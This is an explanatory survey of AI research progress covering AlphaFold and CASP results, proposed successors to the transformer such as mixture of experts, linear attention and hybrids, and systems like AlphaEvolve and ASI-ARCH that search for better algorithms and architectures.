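AlphaFold 2 was built to predict the structures of single proteins, usually in one shape. But many proteins work in groups, called complexes, and change shape as they work. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* says the success rate for predicting complexes rose from 31 per cent in the 2020 contest to 90 per cent in 2022, largely because of a version of AlphaFold 2 adapted for complexes.

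Progress then slowed. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, review the 2024 contest and write that the field seems to have stalled. AlphaFold 3, released that year, was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2. For most single proteins, predictions already agree with experiments as closely as the experiments' own errors allow, but other areas have much more room for improvement:

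- **Complexes:** Predictions were only slightly better than in 2022, and the targets may have been easier. Antibodies attached to their targets were still difficult, and even the most successful group did poorly on three of eight.
- **Drug binding:** AlphaFold 3 placed about half of the drug-like molecules accurately enough to be useful to a chemist, on fairly easy targets. Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were poor. Their rank correlation with the measured strengths was 0.42, so for two molecules chosen at random, the program would pick the stronger binder about 71 per cent of the time.
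- **Moving proteins:** Ten targets had several distinct shapes. For only one did any group accurately predict a shape that was not already known.
- **RNA:** Deep learning did no better than older methods, and both failed when no similar structure was available.

A shortage of data probably explains part of this. Only 116 RNA-only structures became public in 2024. Drug companies have many drug-binding structures but keep them private. Inc. Russia reports that five companies helped train a version of OpenFold on about 20,000 of them. The share of highly accurate predictions rose from about a third to more than half, though independent researchers have not been able to test the model.

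The 2026 contest focuses on these weak areas. The prediction season ended in September, and CASP (2026) plans to publish the results on 29 November.

### Effects on experimental biology

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and its first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and about 200 million structures a year later. Hill and Stein found that biologists have since solved structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before. One reason is that predictions cannot fully replace experiments. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10 per cent of the residues that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. Experiments can also show a protein attached to a particular drug. But structural biologists may simply prefer to continue the work they were trained for.

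AlphaFold made some experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, researchers usually need a similar structure as a starting point for interpreting their measurements. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions were the starting point for more than half of the new X-ray structures that had no close known relative and a reported starting model.

Mohnen and Gans disagree with Hill and Stein about AlphaFold's effect on the amount of experimental work. They compare proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly, and estimate that good predictions increased the rate of new structures by 41 per cent. All of the increase came from further work on proteins with known structures. Laboratories might have achieved this by moving effort towards well-predicted proteins without doing more in total, but Hill and Stein found no sign of such a shift. Both studies are working papers, and the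 disagreement is unresolved.

An earlier analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) was more favourable. According to Google DeepMind's summary (2025), it showed that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 per cent more novel structures. DeepMind supported the study, although Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science* says the lab kept full control of the analysis. A bigger problem is that highly productive biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so part of the difference may have existed without it.

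The clearest benefit so far is in basic research. Hill and Stein compared proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold with those that already had one. The number of papers on the first group, excluding those that report structures, rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the second. Early drug research showed no similar shift by 2024, but the estimates are noisy and miss most of the work inside drug companies. New drugs normally take 10 to 15 years to develop, so any effect on the number of approved drugs would not be visible yet.

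## The search for a successor to the transformer since 2017

Language models have improved quickly since 2017, so machine learning as a whole has not stalled the way protein structure prediction did. Their architecture has changed much less. Most leading models are still transformers, and no rival has shown as large an advantage over the transformer as the transformer showed over the LSTM. Whether architecture has stalled depends partly on how significant one considers mixture of experts, the largest widely adopted change.

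### Modifications to the transformer

Researchers have proposed many improvements to the transformer, but most fail when others test them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than forty of them in the same software and compared each with a 223-million-parameter transformer, keeping either the number of parameters or the number of operations about equal. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly either small changes, such as a different activation function, or ones that made the model slower or gave it more parameters. Several of the helpful changes had also been developed in the software the team used, so a method's success may depend on details of its implementation. The team asked the inventors of 12 methods to check its versions, and the six who replied all confirmed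 that they were correct.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 newer modifications. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and measured their average accuracy on 12 sets of questions. Six modifications seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven made no clear difference.

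With 19 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one should look significant by chance even if none of the changes has any effect. The team therefore divided the threshold by 19, and only two improvements passed. HybridNorm, which changes where the model rescales its numbers, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, trained normally at that size, but it had raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points at 1.2 billion parameters.

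Even Softpick's gain is uncertain, because the team estimated the normal variation between runs from only three runs of the unmodified model. In a test that allows for such a small sample, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is 0.53 per cent, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.26 per cent.

Both studies may undervalue designs that need their own settings, since they mostly used the same settings for every model. Zhao's team also trained on texts of only 1,024 tokens, so designs for long texts had no advantage. The team also found that simpler comparisons based only on loss can make a new architecture look nearly as good as the old one when it is much less useful. Replacing the softmax with a separate function for each attention score raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points.

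### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer, so a larger model takes proportionally more computation to train. Mixture of experts avoids this by replacing the ordinary network in a layer with many separate networks, called experts. A small router scores each expert for each token, the few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token.

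Its training therefore took about an eighteenth of the compute that an ordinary model of the same size would need on the same text. The ordinary model would probably perform better, however, so the compute-equivalent gain is probably less than 18. Controlled comparisons still show a benefit. Narang and colleagues found that mixture of experts was one of the few large changes that improved results for roughly the same number of operations. In 2021, Google researchers reported that their Switch Transformer, a simplified version with one expert per token, trained up to seven times as fast as an ordinary transformer on the same hardware. The main drawback is memory use, because the computer has to store all the experts even though it uses few of them at a time.

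Estimates of the gain range from 2 to 20 for mixture of experts and from about 7 to 77 for the transformer in 2017. If the high estimates for mixture of experts and the low ones for the transformer are right, an architectural advance comparable to the transformer has already happened since 2017. If the reverse is true, mixture of experts is a useful refinement but a much smaller advance than the transformer.

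### Cheaper attention

Other changes target the amount of computation attention requires, which grows with the square of a text's length. Sparse attention reduces it by calculating only those comparisons between tokens that are likely to matter. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek uses in a released model, first runs a lightweight program called an indexer to select the relevant tokens. The indexer still has to score every pair of tokens, according to a report reposted by SoylentNews, so the total work is much smaller but still grows with the square of the length.

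Subquadratic, an American start-up, claims to have removed this last quadratic step. It reports that its attention runs 7.2 times as fast as ordinary attention at 128,000 tokens and 52.2 times as fast at a million. The speedup grows about sevenfold when the text is nearly eight times as long, which is roughly what one would expect if the new method's computation grew in proportion to length. The company also reports 83 per cent on a test of finding information in long texts, against 74 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are its own figures, and it has not released the model's parameters for others to examine. The results also concern long texts, so they do not show whether the design would improve a model trained on ordinary text with the same compute.

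### Replacing attention with a fixed-size state

A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while it generates text. *Priming* (2026) calls this an eidetic memory, because it retains every token exactly. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number, needs 131 gigabytes for this memory at a million tokens.

Linear attention replaces this growing store with a state of fixed size. Without the softmax, the output for a query q is the sum of all the values vᵢ, each multiplied by the dot product of q and its key kᵢ:

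Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The part in brackets does not contain the query, so a model can keep that single sum, add vkᵀ to it for each new token and discard the token.

Suppose a text assigns people to rooms, and the state has only two numbers. Anna's key is (1, 0) and her room is 5. Ben's key is (0, 1) and his room is 8. The state is 5 × (1, 0) + 8 × (0, 1) = (5, 8), and Anna's key retrieves 5. Now Anna moves to room 6. Adding 6 × (1, 0) changes the state to (11, 8), so her key retrieves 11 instead of 6.

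The delta rule corrects this by checking what the key already retrieves and adding only the difference between that and the new value. Anna's key retrieves 5, so the rule adds 1 × (1, 0), and the state becomes (6, 8). But the state still has limited capacity. If Carl's key is (0.6, 0.8) and his room is 20, his key first retrieves 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10. The rule adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8), and the state becomes (12, 16). Carl's key now retrieves 20, but Anna's retrieves 12 and Ben's retrieves 16. Real models have far larger states, but they also mix up facts when a text contains too many.

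State-space models, such as Mamba (2023), are a broader family that includes linear attention. They also multiply the old state by a factor that shrinks it, much as an LSTM's forget gate does. Gated DeltaNet combines such a gate with the delta rule.

All these designs read a text in order, as an LSTM does, but a graphics processor can still train them in parallel. Unlike an LSTM's gates, Mamba's depend only on the layer's input, so the processor can calculate them all at once. Each number h in the state then changes by a simple rule, hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ. Two steps combine into one of the same form:

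h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

The processor can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,024 tokens.

In 2024, Nvidia published one of the largest controlled comparisons of Mamba and the transformer, using models with 8 billion parameters. Pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tests but did worse on tasks that required copying from the text, such as looking up a number in a phone book. This would be expected, since Mamba's state can hold only a limited amount of information.

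### Hybrids

A hybrid uses mostly fixed-state layers, with some attention layers for exact recall. In the same study, Nvidia's hybrid beat its transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. Several released models are now hybrids. Qwen3-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Kimi Linear, from Moonshot AI, both have three fixed-state layers for every attention layer.

*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for combining state-space and attention layers. For certain tasks that require looking up one piece of information to find another, a pure state-space model needs a very large number of parameters, and a pure transformer needs working memory that grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. In a hybrid, the state-space layers can summarise the text and compute how far back the relevant token is,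 and the attention layer can then fetch it. The proof covers specially constructed tasks, so it shows that a hybrid can have an advantage but not how often ordinary text requires a hybrid.

The best evidence on how the advantage scales comes from *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which compares transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids with 60 to 760 million parameters. It fits the same type of scaling law to each:

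L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The hybrid has a clearly lower B than the transformer, but their exponents are statistically indistinguishable. If B falls to B′ and everything else stays the same, the new design reaches the same loss with D′ tokens when B′ / D′^β = B / D^β, so D′ / D = (B′ / B)^(1/β). If β were 0.3, lowering B by 10 per cent would save about 30 per cent of the training tokens at any model size.

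Unlike the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the hybrid's advantage has therefore shown no sign of growing with compute. A small difference in the exponents might have gone undetected, because the largest model in the comparison had fewer than a billion parameters. But Moonshot AI found only a modest gain with larger models, estimating that Kimi Linear was about 1.16 times as efficient to train as a comparable transformer.

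Hybrids have spread mainly because they are cheaper to run. In Kimi Linear, only one layer in four stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, which cuts the memory needed for them by up to 75 per cent.

### Learned long-term memory

Titans, a design that Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, uses a small neural network as its memory and trains that network while the model reads. It extends the delta rule, which stores a value v under a key k by taking one step of gradient descent on the error ½(Sk − v)², where S is the state. The gradient is (Sk − v)k, so subtracting it adds the difference between the new value and the stored one, as in the example of Anna's room. Titans takes the same kind of step on a network with several layers, which can store more complicated relationships than a table of sums. Old information gradually fades, and a token that the memory predicts badly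 changes the memory more because it produces a larger gradient.

The same group developed the idea further in Nested Learning (2025). It treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds, from those that change with every token to those that hardly change after training. The aim is continual learning, in which a model learns new things during use without forgetting what it already knew. Today's models mostly cannot do this, because their parameters stay fixed once training ends.

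Google reported that Titans and Nested Learning both beat transformers and recent recurrent networks of the same size. But the largest models tested had 760 million parameters for Titans and 1.3 billion for Nested Learning. Most of the modifications Zhao's team tested had also looked good to their inventors at small scale, so these results are weak evidence about large models.

The company Pathway calls BDH-CQ, which reasons with vectors instead of words, a "post-transformer" model. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, it has 150 million parameters and solved almost 30 per cent of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 benchmark. A small OpenAI model did slightly better at about 11 times the cost, but Pathway ran this comparison itself. Many other models score far higher, and a puzzle test does not show whether the design can learn language well.

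### Text diffusion and world models

Some of the best-known alternatives keep the transformer but change how it learns. A text diffusion model, for example, learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens and the model predicts them all at once. To write, the model starts with only hidden tokens, fills them in, keeps its most confident guesses and tries the rest again. If it keeps five tokens per round, it writes 100 tokens in 20 rounds, while an ordinary model needs 100 rounds. Each round takes more computation, because the model processes the whole text again.

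LLaDA, a diffusion language model that Chinese researchers published in 2025, has 8 billion parameters. Its developers also trained smaller diffusion models and ordinary language models on the same data, with up to 10²³ FLOP, and the two kinds did about equally well on standard tests. LLaDA is a transformer without the mask that hides later words, and its main potential advantage is that it could generate text faster.

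World models learn to predict how a situation will change, often from video. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has long promoted a version called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). In a video of a tree in the wind, a program that predicts every pixel has to guess the position of every leaf. JEPA instead turns each part of the video into a vector and predicts only the vector of a hidden part from the rest, so it can ignore such details. Training needs a safeguard because the network could otherwise make perfect predictions without learning anything, by producing the same vector for every part.

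The news site Transformer reports that a robot controlled by Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had not seen before. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, wants to extend this to systems that predict the effects of their actions and plan with those predictions. So far, such planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. V-JEPA 2 also uses transformers internally, so JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture) is mainly a different training method, despite its name. JEPA has no language results that can be compared with those of the leading models.

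### Capability since 2024

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90 per cent faster than before. If the transformer's limits were already holding the field back, general capability should have risen more slowly.

The index combines many benchmarks, because any single one becomes useless once models solve nearly all of it. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

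score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here, s determines how sharply the score rises as capability increases. A program finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they were scored on different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The acceleration is good evidence against a general stall. But because the size of a point is arbitrary and benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, it does not mean that models became useful 90 per cent faster.

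Reinforcement learning on reasoning probably explains part of it. The developer gives a language model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and the model writes several attempts at each. Suppose a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If one attempt out of four is correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. Over many problems, models learn to check their own work and to write long chains of reasoning, which use more compute for each answer.

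DeepSeek demonstrated the effect in January 2025. It applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3's base model without changing the architecture, and the share of problems solved on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The timing fits the index only roughly, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the estimated date of the acceleration, which is hard to determine precisely.

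Reinforcement learning may add less new ability than these scores suggest. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that models given enough attempts at each problem solved more problems before reinforcement learning than after it. A model that succeeds on average once in 50 attempts has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success in 200, so training can greatly improve its score on a single attempt without teaching it to solve anything new. The models in that study were fairly small, and longer training may have different effects.

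### Whether a new architecture is needed

Several prominent researchers expect the present approach to fall short, for different reasons. LeCun believes that predicting text cannot give a system a good enough understanding of the physical world. *Transformer* uses driving to illustrate the related problem of slow learning. A teenager in Florida needs about 50 hours of practice for a licence, while the AI that drives Waymo's taxis has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the teenager has already spent years learning to see and move. It also concerns a driving system rather than a language model, though language models do need far more text than any person could read.

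Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, argues that scaling was the main source of progress from 2020 to 2025 and that the field is now returning to an "age of research". He thinks today's models generalise much worse than people do, and that making them a hundred times larger would not fix this. He has not said publicly what should replace them. Jerry Tworek, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, once thought reinforcement learning was the last missing piece. According to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), he now says reinforcement learning has not led to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks), and he is working on the next architecture.

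Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues that the brain uses a learning method that language models lack. Humans invented language, mathematics and technology from scratch, whereas language models learn from text that already records these discoveries. Because the brain also runs on little power, he thinks a small group could develop such a method with modest computing resources, and that it could then improve very quickly. Critics usually reply that the first version of a new method tends to work badly, as the perceptron did, so progress would be more gradual.

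Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects a new architecture but does not claim that AGI depends on one. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes him as betting that there is "another new architecture to find" that would be as big a gain over the transformer as the transformer was over the LSTM, and as advising people to use AI to look for it. Altman apparently made the remark in a talk to students at Stanford University on 14 February 2026, and seems to have offered no technical evidence for it.

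Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that scaling would not lead to AGI, overreads the remark when he treats it as a concession. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), Altman told the same students that those in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that in another talk at Stanford, he called betting against further scaling "quite misguided". He pointed to an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture, which is evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what people already know. He also conceded that language models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that require good judgement.

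Altman has a financial interest in scaling, as LeCun does in world models. But Altman's two positions are compatible. The transformer may be good enough to reach AGI, and a company that spends billions on training would still benefit greatly from an architecture that needed a tenth of the compute.

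## Programs and agents that search for better algorithms and architectures

Altman advises using AI to look for better architectures, and researchers have done so since at least 2016. The early search programs combined parts that people had specified. Later systems use a language model to rewrite code. The newest are research agents, which are AI systems that propose, run and interpret experiments with little human direction. These systems have found real improvements, but most have been small.

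### Neural architecture search

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used one neural network to design others. A recurrent network called the controller specified an image-recognition network one choice at a time, including how many filters each layer had and which earlier layers fed into it. A program then built the network, trained it and measured its accuracy on images not used in training. Reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to repeat choices that had led to high accuracy. The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics processors. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the best network had an error rate of 3.65 per cent, about as good as the best human-designed networks.

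Most of the computation went into training every candidate from scratch. By 2018, researchers had cut the search to less than a day on a single graphics processor by letting all candidates share the parameters of one large network. Each candidate is then a path through that network, so a program can score it without training it separately. These scores are approximate, because parameters that work well on one path may not suit another.

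Random search turned out to be hard to beat. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar used random search with shared parameters to reach an error rate of 2.85 per cent on CIFAR-10, where DARTS, a leading search method, had reached 2.76 per cent. This is partly because 300 random picks have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of the best 1 per cent of designs, however many designs there are. A cleverer search then helps only if the very best designs are much better than the rest of the top 1 per cent. They rarely were, because people had limited the choice to building blocks that already worked well.

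David So, Le and colleagues at Google also searched for better transformers. For the Evolved Transformer (2019), they started from the original transformer and repeatedly made random changes to the best designs found so far. The resulting model, with about 7 million parameters, scored 0.7 BLEU points higher than a transformer of the same size.

For Primer (2021), So's team let the search change more basic operations inside the building blocks. Primer's two main improvements were simple: squaring the output of the rectified linear unit, and adding a small convolution over neighbouring tokens when the model calculates its queries, keys and values. The team reported that a version with 500 million parameters reached the same loss as an older transformer, T5, with a quarter of the training compute. A compute-equivalent gain of 4 would be large for a refinement, but the full design did not replace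 the standard transformer.

### AlphaEvolve

A language model can propose changes that nobody has listed in advance, because it can edit the program code directly. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system at Google DeepMind that works as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores any version of the program.
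2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier version from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes edits. The team used Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of quick proposals and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new version. It can start with easy tests and drop weak versions before the expensive ones.
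5. It stores the new version with its score and returns to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model as the source of variation. The database keeps different kinds of programs, not only the best one.

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals and can change hundreds of lines of code, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system from the same company, needed millions and changed only 10 to 20 lines. Because it has fewer proposals to test, AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on each one, though a thousand such tests would still take 100,000 hours.

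Novikov's team applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Other groups can achieve some of these results without Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

The main limitation is the scoring function. AlphaEvolve can only work on problems where a program can judge the answers, which rules out experiments that people have to carry out by hand. Writing a good scoring function can also be a research project. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints that would lead it to valid solutions.

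### Multiplying matrices with fewer steps

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in a neural network. The usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices A and B takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries of the result C is the sum of two products. For example, c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁.

In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out his products:

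- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

The entries of C are then sums and differences of these products:

- c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆
- c₁₂ = p₁ + p₂
- c₂₁ = p₃ + p₆
- c₂₂ = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃

For c₁₂, p₁ + p₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, as required.

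The method needs more additions than the usual one, but its advantage grows with the size of the matrices. A 4-by-4 matrix consists of four 2-by-2 blocks, and Strassen's formulas still hold if each letter stands for a block instead of a number. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices then takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49, compared with 64 in the usual way. The same step works for 8-by-8 matrices and so on, so multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.807 multiplications instead of n³, where 2.807 is the base-2 logarithm of 7.

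AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for better formulas, rather than writing the formulas itself. The program starts with random coefficients for a fixed number of products and adjusts them by gradient descent, as in training a neural network, until the formulas give the correct result. The coefficients have to be exact, so the evaluation rounds them to whole or half numbers. The score depended on how few multiplications the formulas needed and how many random starts reached that number. AlphaEvolve's 15 successive edits included changing the starting values, adding random noise and penalizing coefficients far from whole or half numbers.

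The improved programs beat the best known method for 14 sizes of matrix. For two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers, one of them found a method with 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years, but the claim needs some qualification:

- In 2022, an earlier DeepMind system had found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.
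- Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed for ordinary numbers, but they do not work when the letters stand for blocks, so they are no help with larger matrices.
- Dumas and colleagues note in passing that an earlier paper had announced a similar result to AlphaEvolve's.

Using complex numbers was also a practical drawback. One complex multiplication takes three or four ordinary ones, so the new method saved nothing for small matrices of ordinary numbers. Dumas and colleagues removed this drawback a month after Google's announcement. Multiplying A by an invertible matrix V, and B by V's inverse, leaves the product unchanged, since (AV)(V⁻¹B) = AB. Each such substitution turns one valid method into another with the same number of multiplications, and they found a substitution that made all the coefficients fractions or whole numbers. Their version works in any number system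 except those in which 1 + 1 = 0. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) later presented a more accurate method with 48 multiplications.

Applied recursively to larger matrices, a method that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49 lowers the exponent in the multiplication count from 2.807 to 2.7925. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns take six rounds of splitting into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, so the number of multiplications falls from 49⁶ to 48⁶, or by about 12 per cent. The real saving would be smaller or might disappear, because the method also needs many additions and has to move more data.

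None of this improved the best known general exponent of matrix multiplication. That exponent describes how the amount of computation grows as matrices become arbitrarily large, and by 2024 mathematicians had reduced it to less than 2.372. Their methods become faster than simpler ones only for matrices far too large to use in practice. AlphaEvolve's result applies to one small matrix size, for which an efficient method might be useful.

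### AlphaEvolve's gains at Google

The gains in Google's own training were modest. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up large matrix multiplications for Gemini that made the routine 23 per cent faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. If "23 per cent faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the routine's running time fell by about 19 per cent, so it must have taken only about 5 per cent of the training time. The company also reported a speed-up of up to 32.5 per cent in a routine that calculates attention, and a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

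Saving a small percentage of Google's computing budget is worth a lot of money, and the search for a faster routine could use an existing measure, the routine's running time. But these changes only make the same calculations run faster and leave the architecture as it was. A 1 per cent reduction in training time is a gain of about 1.01 times, and even the lowest estimate of the transformer's gain over the LSTM is several times larger.

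### ASI-ARCH

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that searched for better variants of DeltaNet, a linear-attention architecture built on the delta rule. The title refers to AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that won a Go match in 2016 with the help of a move that surprised experts.

In each round, ASI-ARCH picks one of its ten best designs at random and shows a language model this design, four other good ones and summaries of earlier experiments. The model proposes a change, explains it and writes the code. Other language models check that the idea is new and that the code doesn't let the network see the tokens it must predict. If the training run fails, the system returns the error message so the model can correct the code. Another model then analyses the result and adds relevant findings from published papers.

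The score of a new design is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1. The first depends on the improvement in loss, the second depends on the improvement in benchmark results, and the third is a language model's rating of the design's quality and originality. The system discards any design whose loss is more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's, because such a large improvement probably means the network had access to the answers. This check is sensible for small changes, but it could also discard a real breakthrough.

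The search ran 1,773 experiments and used 20,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or about 11 per experiment. Most of the networks had 20 million parameters. The team retrained the promising designs with 340 million parameters and five finalists with 1.3 billion. The paper now reports 105 successful designs, down from 106 in its first version. At 340 million parameters, these scored 0.27 to 2.48 percentage points higher than Gated DeltaNet, a stronger model designed by people.

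The margins were small at 1.3 billion parameters. The best finalist averaged 0.97 points more than DeltaNet, while Mamba2, another model designed by people, beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.34 points. One of the five finalists did worse than Mamba2.

Liu's team also tested whether the lessons from the search apply to other models. ASI-ARCH summarised the successful designs in a set of rules and applied them to three other kinds of fixed-state model with 340 million parameters.

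| Model | Gain in average score | Score before the changes | Score after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 2.05 | 45.55 | 47.60 |
| Mamba2 | 0.35 | 47.84 | 48.19 |
| HGRN2 | 0.14 | 47.67 | 47.81 |

The rules helped GLA, the weakest model, nearly catch up with Mamba2 and HGRN2, which hardly improved. This suggests that the search mostly rediscovered good practice that those two models already incorporated.

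### Objections to ASI-ARCH

The comparisons give every model the same amount of text but not the same computing time. At 1.3 billion parameters, the finalists processed 3,426 to 4,168 tokens a second in training, compared with 5,063 for DeltaNet. DeltaNet could therefore have trained on 21 to 48 per cent more text in the time a finalist needed, which might have removed much of the difference. The finalists also needed 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 11 for DeltaNet.

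The baseline is uncertain too. The unmodified DeltaNet with 20 million parameters has a loss of 4.57 in the main results, but a DeltaNet of the same size has a loss of 4.39 in a later comparison with another search program. The settings may have differed, but the gap is larger than the improvement that most of the 105 designs achieved at that size.

Liu and colleagues also claim a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of successful designs grew in proportion to computing time. But the count included every design that beat the same fixed baseline. If 6 per cent of attempts pass that test, the count grows linearly even if the system learns nothing and the best design never improves. A better measure would be how the best score changes with computing time.

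People also chose where ASI-ARCH searched, instructing it to start from DeltaNet and not to use ordinary attention. This excluded hybrids of fixed-state layers and attention, which have done best in comparisons with the transformer. ASI-ARCH was therefore looking for improvements to one family of models, and it never tested its designs against the leading transformers.

ASI-ARCH, a system built for architecture research, seems able to find small improvements at a small scale with little human help. Liu and colleagues compared it with OpenEvolve, an open-source program similar to AlphaEvolve, using the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-ARCH produced valid designs in 37.4 per cent of attempts, against 8.3 per cent for OpenEvolve, and its best design had a lower loss. It did about as well when a language model, instead of people, chose the published papers it drew on.

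### Five-minute experiments

The simplest research loop needs only one file of code and one graphics processor. Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, describe autoresearch, a prototype by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. A language model edits the training program, which then runs for exactly five minutes. If the resulting model predicts text better, the agent keeps the edit, and otherwise it restores the old version. It can carry out nearly a hundred experiments in an eight-hour night. (Jain and colleagues also report results for a system of their own, but they claim to have retrained a Claude model whose parameters are not public, so those results are doubtful.)

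Autoresearch measures error in bits per byte, which allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. This is like the loss, but it uses base-2 logarithms and divides by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. For example, a loss of 0.69 per token is one bit per token, or 0.25 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes.

The fixed time limit avoids one problem with ASI-ARCH's comparisons because slower designs get fewer training steps, but it also favours ideas that help early in training. Jain and colleagues claim that the ranking after five minutes reflects real differences in capability, but this is true only for five-minute runs. When Gundlach's team compared transformers with LSTMs, they found only a small part of the transformer's advantage in the smallest models. An agent that relied on tiny experiments might have kept the transformer as a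 minor improvement or missed it.

### Ten weeks with one agent

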